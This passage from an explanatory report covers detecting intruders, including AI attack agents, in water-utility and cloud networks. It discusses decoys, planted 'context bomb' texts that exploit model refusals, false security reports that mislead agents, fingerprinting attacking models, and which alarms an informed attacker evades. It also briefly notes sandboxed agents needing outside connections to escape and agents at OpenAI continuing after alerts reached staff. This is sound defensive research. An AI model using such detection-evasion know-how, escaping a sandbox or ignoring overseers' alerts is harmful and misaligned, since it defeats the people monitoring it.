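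Dragos objects to relying on prevention alone. It accepts that firewalls, segmentation, password changes and patches remain necessary, but expects them to become less effective by themselves as AI models improve, so it argues that organizations also need to monitor their industrial networks and respond to what they find. Dragos sells such monitoring, and its evidence from Monterrey is mixed, because a password was enough to stop the attacker at the industrial gateway. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* also urges water utilities to prioritize early detection, but it relies on Dragos's account of the same intrusion.

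The argument holds even without that case. Suppose an intruder on the office network has a 1 percent chance each day of getting past the barrier to the plant. The chance of getting through is 97 percent over a year, but about 10 percent if somebody finds and removes the intruder after ten days. A barrier of this kind mostly delays an intruder, which helps only if somebody uses the time to respond. A one-way gateway or an undersized pump depends less on a quick response, because the intruder gains little by trying again.

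### Whether defenders gain more because they know their own systems

Some security specialists expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. Miessler (2023), in *Who Will AI Help More—Attackers or Defenders?*, predicted that attackers would have the advantage for three to five years, while defenders lacked AI with enough context about their networks, applications, users and policies. Once defenders had it, he expected them to find and fix weaknesses first, because attackers would never have information as complete and current. He called the timing a guess and limited the prediction to organizations with fully context-aware AI.

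Schneier (2025), in *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance*, quoted this conclusion and agreed with it. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts that attackers will gain in the short term and defenders in the long term. A Google Cloud article gives a reason that doesn't depend on knowing the system better: a flaw stays fixed once a defender fixes it.

The most direct evidence comes from the security company Aikido, which ran 1,000 AI penetration tests, or authorized attempts to break into a system. According to daily.dev's *Anthropic Mythos cybersecurity risks*, tests with full access to the source code found seven times as many critical problems as tests with partial knowledge. Aikido has an interest in this result, and the systems in the two groups may have differed in other ways. If the figure is right, full access helps testers find many more critical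 problems, and an attacker who steals the source code would get the same benefit.

Defenders also have to act on what they know. In a September 2026 update, Miessler wrote that attackers' biggest advantage now is the bureaucracy that defenders work inside. At the invented utility, the manager has known about the old computer since the afternoon of the inventory, and an intruder with an AI model might need two days to find it. If the gateway has to wait six months for a budget, the manager's head start won't help unless somebody unplugs the cable in the meantime.

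bulutmf argues in *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* that AI's mistakes also harm defenders more than attackers. An attacker whose model suggests 200 ways in may be happy if four of them work, but four wrong changes among 200 suggested for a firewall may be a serious problem for the defender, since one could cut off the pumps. But defenders control the sensors and the points where rules apply, so they can check a model's suggestion against what is happening on the system.

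The claim is therefore plausible for organizations that know their systems well and can change them quickly. Those that don't know their systems have no advantage for AI to increase. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), similarly says that organizations must lay the foundations for the defender's advantage now.

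### The records that an advantage requires

Miessler's defender needs an accurate description of the system in a form a model can read. NCSC's *Maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, which it wrote with agencies from six other countries, explains how to maintain such a description for industrial systems. CISA's *Creating and Maintaining a Definitive View of Your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture* describes the result as a "definitive record" for both old and new installations, which draws on inventories and other data and is continually updated.

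At the invented utility, the record should list what each machine is for, what it may contact, who can change it and which outside companies have access. It should also give the safe range for each physical process, the correct version of each controller's program and the steps for running the plant by hand. A model could compare this record with the network every night and list the differences. If it found an unknown computer, a staff member would still have to decide whether it belongs there.

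The record also has to stay correct. Skadden's *US and UK Issue Joint Cybersecurity Guidance for Operational Technology Systems* (2025) mentions change management, with clearly defined duties, as protection against distortion over time. If 3 percent of the correct entries go out of date each month and nobody fixes them, 69 percent are still right after a year. If an answer depends on five entries, all five would then be right only about 16 percent of the time. A model working from such a record could give confident but wrong answers about the owner's network, while an intruder who had just explored the network would have current information.

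### If somebody steals the record

A complete record of a system is the description an attacker would want. Skadden notes that attackers value this information highly and that collecting it concentrates the risk. ISMS.online's *When It Comes to OT, Visibility Is the Foundation of Effective Security* lists identity data, design information and safety assessments among the record's possible contents, and reports the NCSC's warning that attackers could use the record to choose which components to target.

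This makes the defender's advantage awkward to use. A paper record in a locked drawer is hard to steal from another country, but a model can't compare it with the network every night. Once a model can read the record, so can an intruder who takes over the model's account. The utility can reduce the risk by running the model on a separate computer with no internet connection and giving it read-only access. It should also keep the parts of the record in separate files, since the model that checks connections doesn't need the safety assessments. Neither file should contain passwords or the list of decoys.

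If a thief gets the record anyway, the manager can change any exposed passwords that day and move the decoy within the hour. But the thief will still have a correct map of the pumping station for months, perhaps years, because nobody will rebuild the station. The manager should give testers the same stolen pages and have them show what the thief could now do.

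## Detecting an intruder who makes few mistakes

The new barriers at the invented water utility leave it with fewer alarms than before. An intruder who has stolen the written record will not open the decoy file, log in at three in the morning or search the network for the controllers. But the staff can still watch for actions the intruder must take to reach the goal. Changing the chlorine dose requires a command to the controller that runs the dosing pump, however much the intruder knows. In the detection formula, an alarm on that command does not depend on *e*, the chance of a local error at each step.

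### Alarms on acts the goal requires

To find such acts, the manager can start from the damage an intruder might want to do and work backwards. To change the dose, an intruder must send a command from a computer that the controller accepts commands from, and to do that they must first log in to the computer or break into it. The manager can put an alarm at any of these points, but it has to distinguish the intruder from an employee doing the same thing. An informed intruder can copy an employee's working hours, but would find it much harder to supply a work order that a second person has approved in a separate system.

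In their August advisory on Siemens controllers, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA list signs of a possible intrusion. The full-description test shows which of these signs would still reveal an intruder who knows the plant.

| Sign in the advisory | Would it expose an intruder with a full description? |
|---|---|
| Scanning of one address after another | No, because the intruder already has the addresses |
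| Activity at unusual hours | No, if the intruder works when the staff do |
| Connections from an unexpected country | No, if the intruder already controls a computer in the plant |
| Monitoring software that nobody authorized | Only if the intruder needs software the plant doesn't have |
| Commands outside a scheduled maintenance period | Only if the intruder can't wait for the next one |
| Commands from a computer that engineers don't use | Yes, unless the intruder takes over an engineer's computer |
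| Configuration changes without a work order | Yes, if the intruder can't create or alter work orders |

The signs at the top of the table can still expose less informed intruders. The work-order check also produces few false alarms. If the utility changes controller settings 60 times a year and staff forget the work order once in 20 changes, the manager has three false alarms a year to look into. An alarm on logins outside working hours might go off three times a week, because operators get called out at night, and after a few months staff would stop checking it.

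An alarm on the final command may come too late. If the wrong dose reaches customers in half an hour and the manager needs an hour to respond, the alarm only shortens the incident. The utility can have the controller hold unusual changes until somebody confirms them, or it can put an alarm earlier on the intruder's route. Segmentation helps with the earlier alarm because, when only one engineering computer may send commands, the intruder has to take over that computer first, and staff can watch one computer far more closely than thirty.

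A thief with a stolen password also has to use it from somewhere. If the login system has a record of each employee's devices, a login from a different device triggers an alert, as the second phone did at FireEye. A thief who has taken over the employee's own laptop triggers no such alert, so only the account's later activity can reveal the theft. The comparable act for an AI agent is contacting a destination that isn't on the approved list. Even an agent that has read every setting in its sandbox has to connect to something outside to get out.

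### Decoys create ignorance on purpose

Most defenses that depend on an intruder's ignorance get weaker as the intruder learns true facts about the system, but decoys work by adding false information. An intruder who has found 100 machines, 50 of them decoys, still has to work out which are real. An intruder who can't tell and picks five at random has about a 3 percent chance of avoiding every decoy. General knowledge of networks doesn't improve those odds much, but an intruder with a list of the decoys can avoid them all.

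Professional testers have found it very hard to tell decoys from real machines. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes a team of three who attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart. The first time, nobody had told them about the decoys, which made up 19 percent of the machines in that part of the network but drew 83 percent of the team's attacks. When the attacks failed, the testers blamed their typing or their tools. Before the second exercise, they learned that there were decoys, which made them more cautious but didn't help them avoid any. In the third, the researchers warned them about decoys but used none. The testers spent much of their time looking for decoys and confidently labeled some real machines as fake.

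That result needed checking because it came from only three people, who could also learn from one exercise to the next. In the much larger Tularosa Study, professional testers each spent a day attacking an identical copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. About half the testers also faced 50 decoys, which answered scans as real machines would but could not be broken into. Some testers in each group received a warning that there might be deception on the network. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analyzed the results for 123 testers.

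Every tester who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. These testers targeted an average of 23 real machines, compared with 32 for testers without decoys. Six of them downloaded valuable files, compared with 13 of the others, but that difference was not quite statistically significant.

The warning made the decoys more effective. Warned testers set off their first decoy alert after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for the others, apparently because the warned testers went looking for the deception. They also set off more alerts in total, but only half as many of them tried to log in to a decoy. One of them wrote, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot," meaning a decoy machine. A warning without any decoys had no statistically significant effect.

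The testers had only a day, faced no live defenders and lost nothing by setting off an alert, so they probably took more risks than a criminal would. The warning also mentioned deception without identifying any decoys, whereas a full description would list them all. An owner can therefore announce that a network contains decoys without weakening the defense much, and may even gain from it, but has to keep the list secret.

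### What AI agents do with decoys

AI agents touch decoys too. Tracebit, a security company that sells decoys, ran ten models against a cloud account 951 times. Its *AI Agents vs. Canaries* reports that the models took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator rights. In 95.9 percent of those runs, a decoy alert came first, with a median lead of eight minutes. A lead of eight minutes gives a program plenty of time to suspend an account, but gives a person very little time to read the alert, understand it and call somebody.

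Tracebit's figures don't show how much a decoy adds to an ordinary repair. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested this with a small model and a service that leaked a real access key. The model used the key to export protected records in all 20 attempts. After Ghifiardi closed the leak, the model failed in all 20, though with so few attempts its true success rate could still be as high as 16 percent. Putting a fake key where the real one had been also stopped every attempt, so the decoy prevented no more exports than the repair alone. But the decoy exposed the model in 19 of the 20 attempts, and the system then cut the model off.

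The decoy's position also mattered. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi had left the leak open and put decoys beside it. The model took the real key and never touched the decoys, since it already had what it needed. Owners should therefore repair a weakness before putting a decoy in its place.

Ghifiardi also connected a decoy to an automatic response. When an attacker logged in to the decoy, the service began refusing the attacker's otherwise valid credential within about 0.3 seconds, while all 100 requests from a legitimate user went through. But in another trial, a legitimate AI agent lost its access because it used a decoy key that seemed to have leaked, even though its instructions contained the correct one. Decoys used to cause almost no false alarms because employees had no reason to touch them. Organizations that run their own AI agents can no longer count on that, so their automatic responses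 should be easy to reverse. Ghifiardi's suspensions ended after 15 minutes.

Some decoys also divert the attack to a place where it does no harm. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had a model read the source code of web applications, predict where attackers would strike, and plan fake pages and credentials. Once a visitor uses one of the fakes or sends an attack to one of the predicted places, a router passes all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of 40 real applications without this defense and five with it. The researchers had developed the defense on those same applications, so they also tested it against ARTEX, an open-source attack program that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. ARTEX compromised 20 of the 40 applications without the defense and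 none with it, although nine of the 40 defended runs were invalid. On 20 new applications, the number it compromised fell from 15 to none.

In about half of the defended runs, ARTEX's attack worked on the copy instead of the real application. On 30 of 120 tasks it reported a planted secret as genuine, and in five of those reports it labeled a different item as a decoy. Part of this defense would pass the full-description test, because an attacker who knows which pages are fake can ignore them but still has to attack the page that is really weak. That attack goes to the copy if the defender's model predicted the right page. The remaining danger is an attack that reaches the real application before the router has identified the attacker.

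### Text that stops or misleads an agent

Defenders can also use weaknesses that language models have and people don't. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes 15 techniques that exploit a model's biases and limited memory, for instance by drawing it into an endless loop. The techniques protected all 11 practice machines in the paper's tests.

Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes a simpler method. The company planted a decoy secret containing a short text on a subject that AI developers make their models refuse to discuss. An attacking agent that reads the text often stops, and the decoy raises an alarm at the same time. In 152 runs with five models, the share in which the agent gained administrator rights fell from 57 percent to 5 percent. For Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest attacker of the five, it fell from 93 percent to zero.

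Different texts work on different models. Text about dangerous biology stopped Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while text about subjects that are politically sensitive in China stopped most runs by the Chinese models. Agents still completed some part of an attack in 15 percent of runs, but they set off the decoy's alarm in every one of those runs. The comparison runs had no decoys, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the text from that of the decoy around it. A decoy that only raised an alarm would probably have changed little, though, since nobody was responding to the alarms.

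Warnings about deception also affect AI agents, and more than they affected the people in the Tularosa Study. According to Tracebit, telling an agent that it might face deception cut full compromises from 20 percent to 3 percent. Cox (2026) points out in *Context bombs* that defenders can't use this directly because they don't write the attacker's instructions. However, they do write much of what the agent reads once it is inside.

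Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) tested nine kinds of planted material on seven models in 773 runs. One was a false security report that described real targets as decoys. With only that report planted, four of the models reached any objective in two of 40 runs, down from 39 of 40. The agents left real, vulnerable targets alone because they believed the targets were traps. With all nine kinds together, those four models never reached an objective. OpenAI's Astra still reached at least one in eight of ten runs, though its average run lasted 81 minutes, up from nine.

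### Identifying the model behind an attack

Since different texts stop different models, it helps to know which model is attacking. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built false services that make an agent do something revealing before it gets credentials. One service asks for a written record of the change the agent is supposedly making. Models differ in how they word and organize this record and which details they include, so a program can compare the text with samples from known models.

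Using this evidence and any model name the agent gave, the program picked the right model out of 15 about 90 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a random guess. Other checks identify the software that runs the model, for example by measuring how long it waits for a slow reply. They picked the right software from four options in 92 percent of runs. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the names became useless as evidence, but the models' writing still helped to identify them.

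Such a match might connect two attacks on different companies, but it doesn't identify a person, because thousands of people may use the same model. A model released last week won't be among the samples, so an owner who relies on the match to choose which text to plant may choose the wrong one.

### How long these results will last

Texts that trigger a refusal will probably stop working first. Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, notes that they work only on models with guardrails, which are built-in limits on what a model will do. He expects more attackers to run models without guardrails on their own computers. Tracebit had not tested such models. Texts planted now will probably help for months rather than years.

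Methods that waste an agent's time or mislead it work until models learn to recognize them. Astra's eight successes in ten suggest that the strongest models can already do so to some extent. Tracebit has found more capable models harder to deceive, and expects its published research to end up in new models' training data. The 2025 result on 11 practice machines is weaker evidence still. *The Best Defense is a Good Offense* (2024), an earlier version of the same work, tested four early attack tools, one of which needed a person to run its commands.

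Ordinary decoys should last longer, because a well-made false credential looks just like a real one until somebody tries it, but many decoys are not well made. Tracebit acknowledges that AI can quickly pick out decoys that don't match their surroundings, and no longer considers a successful test from three months ago good enough. Fitting the decoy to the organization helps. In *PHANTOM* (2026), three simulated scanners would have flagged 13 percent of tailored credentials, compared with 39 percent of those made from a template. Attacking agents can also recognize decoys and avoid them. Pasquini and colleagues mention one that correctly identified open-source decoys in 97 percent of cases when its instructions described what to look for and 19 percent when they didn't.

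The human results may still apply to people who work without AI, since the results depend on how people deal with uncertainty. But the Tularosa testers, who worked around 2017, couldn't ask a model to compare 100 machines, and a tester who could might not have been fooled so easily.

### Changing the system regularly

*Honeyquest* (2024), a study of how tempting different decoys are, cites a 1999 argument that deception works only if the picture it presents keeps changing. Owners can do the same with real machines by periodically changing their addresses, names and credentials. An intruder who relies on an old description then starts making mistakes about the local system again, such as connecting to an abandoned address. If the owner has left a decoy there, the connection triggers an alarm.

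How often the utility needs to make changes depends on how fast the intruder works. Suppose it changes its machines' addresses every 30 days, and a human intruder needs ten days after copying the network map to make use of it. The chance that the addresses change during that time is one in three. For an AI agent that needs only one day, the chance is one in 30. To restore the one in three chance, the utility would have to change the addresses every three days.

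Every change makes work for legitimate users. If each of the utility's eleven employees spends ten minutes adjusting to a change, monthly changes take 22 hours of staff time a year, and changes every three days take about 223 hours. The employees will also make the mistakes that were supposed to expose the intruder. With changes every three days, if one employee tries an old address after each change, the decoys at those addresses will cause about 120 false alarms a year. Programs that contain the old addresses stop working, and the baseline becomes less useful because so much of the traffic is new. In a plant, an operator who can't find the pump controls in an emergency may be a bigger danger than the intruder.

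The easiest things to change are therefore those that only computers have to track, such as credentials that last for a single session, and those that nobody uses, such as decoys. Changing either kind works best against an intruder who has only a stolen description of the system. An intruder who is still inside can look up the new details, but doing so gives defenders another chance to notice the intrusion.

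### Running a full-knowledge test

A full-knowledge test measures how much detection remains when the attacker already knows the system. Two groups of testers with similar skills get the same goal, starting point and time limit. One group, chosen by a coin toss, also gets the full description of the system. The staff who respond to alerts should not know about either exercise, and the two should be several weeks apart so that nobody recognizes the second. Someone who knows about both exercises records every alert and response, and can stop the testers if something goes wrong.

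Suppose a large water company runs six exercises of each kind on a copy of one of its plants. The testers try to get a simulated overdose of chlorine to customers, which takes 30 minutes from when they send the command.

| Result | Without the description | With the description |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy alert | 4 of 6 exercises | None |
| Scanning alert | 5 of 6 | None |
| Alert on a command without a work order | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
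| Median time from first alert to response | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Staff stopped the testers in time | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The staff stopped four uninformed groups and one informed group, so three quarters of the company's protection came from the testers' ignorance. The work-order alarm went off more often against informed testers because more of them got as far as sending the command. It worked every time, but the staff usually needed 90 minutes to respond and had only 30. The company needs a faster response, or a controller that holds such commands until somebody approves them, rather than another alarm.

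Twelve exercises are too few to give a reliable percentage. If the description made no difference, chance would put at least four of the five successes in the uninformed group about 12 percent of the time. The results for single alarms are easier to trust because they have an obvious explanation. Testers who already have a list of addresses don't need to scan for them.

The fourth exercise in Ferguson-Walter's case study came close to a full-knowledge test. The three testers received the decoy product's user guide and marketing material beforehand, which gave them general knowledge of the product but not a list of the local decoys. By then they had also practiced on that network. They still found the decoys harder to identify than they had expected, but they avoided detection by returning to slower, older methods. Their result is a good reason to record how long testers take. If a description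 of the defense lets an intruder work unseen but at half the speed, the defenders' other alarms have more time to detect the intrusion.

AI agents make these tests much cheaper, and each run can start with no memory of the last. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a separate copy of the institute's research platform that had the same detection systems. Agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data that a researcher should not see. One model found a five-step route to such data for less than £150. The whole project cost less than £1,000 in model time.

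A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced one flagged repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected traffic. If AISI had owned only the basic system, neither informed nor uninformed agents would have caused any alerts. An owner who saw no difference between the two might conclude that detection didn't depend on attackers' ignorance of the local system, when the alerting system had failed to detect either group. An owner therefore has to check how many alerts the uninformed agents caused before comparing them with the informed ones.

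AISI did not compare informed agents with uninformed ones, so we don't know which of the two signs would remain if the agent were informed. Repeated attempts to assume credentials suggest that the agent was trying identities it couldn't use, and a full description of the system would have let it avoid most of those attempts. The unexpected traffic seems more likely to persist if the goal is to take data out. AISI's cyber ranges can't answer this question because they have no defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the institute plans to simulate networks with detection tools and real-time response.

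AISI separately gave a coding agent the platform's source code, which is much of what an informed tester would have. This method produced the most reports of serious flaws but also the most noise, because many of the flaws were harmless in practice or the platform already had protection against them. Experienced engineers had to sort the reports, so the method that was easiest to set up took the most human time. A company that uses AI models as informed testers should set aside engineers' time for this sorting.

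The small utility can't afford twelve exercises, but it can test its most important alarm in an afternoon. The contractor, who knows every defense in the building, sends a harmless command to the dosing controller without a work order, and the manager notes how long it takes someone to call and ask about it. The manager should also note whether the caller knows how to stop the pump, because at OpenAI in June the agents carried on even after an accurate alert reached the people on call.
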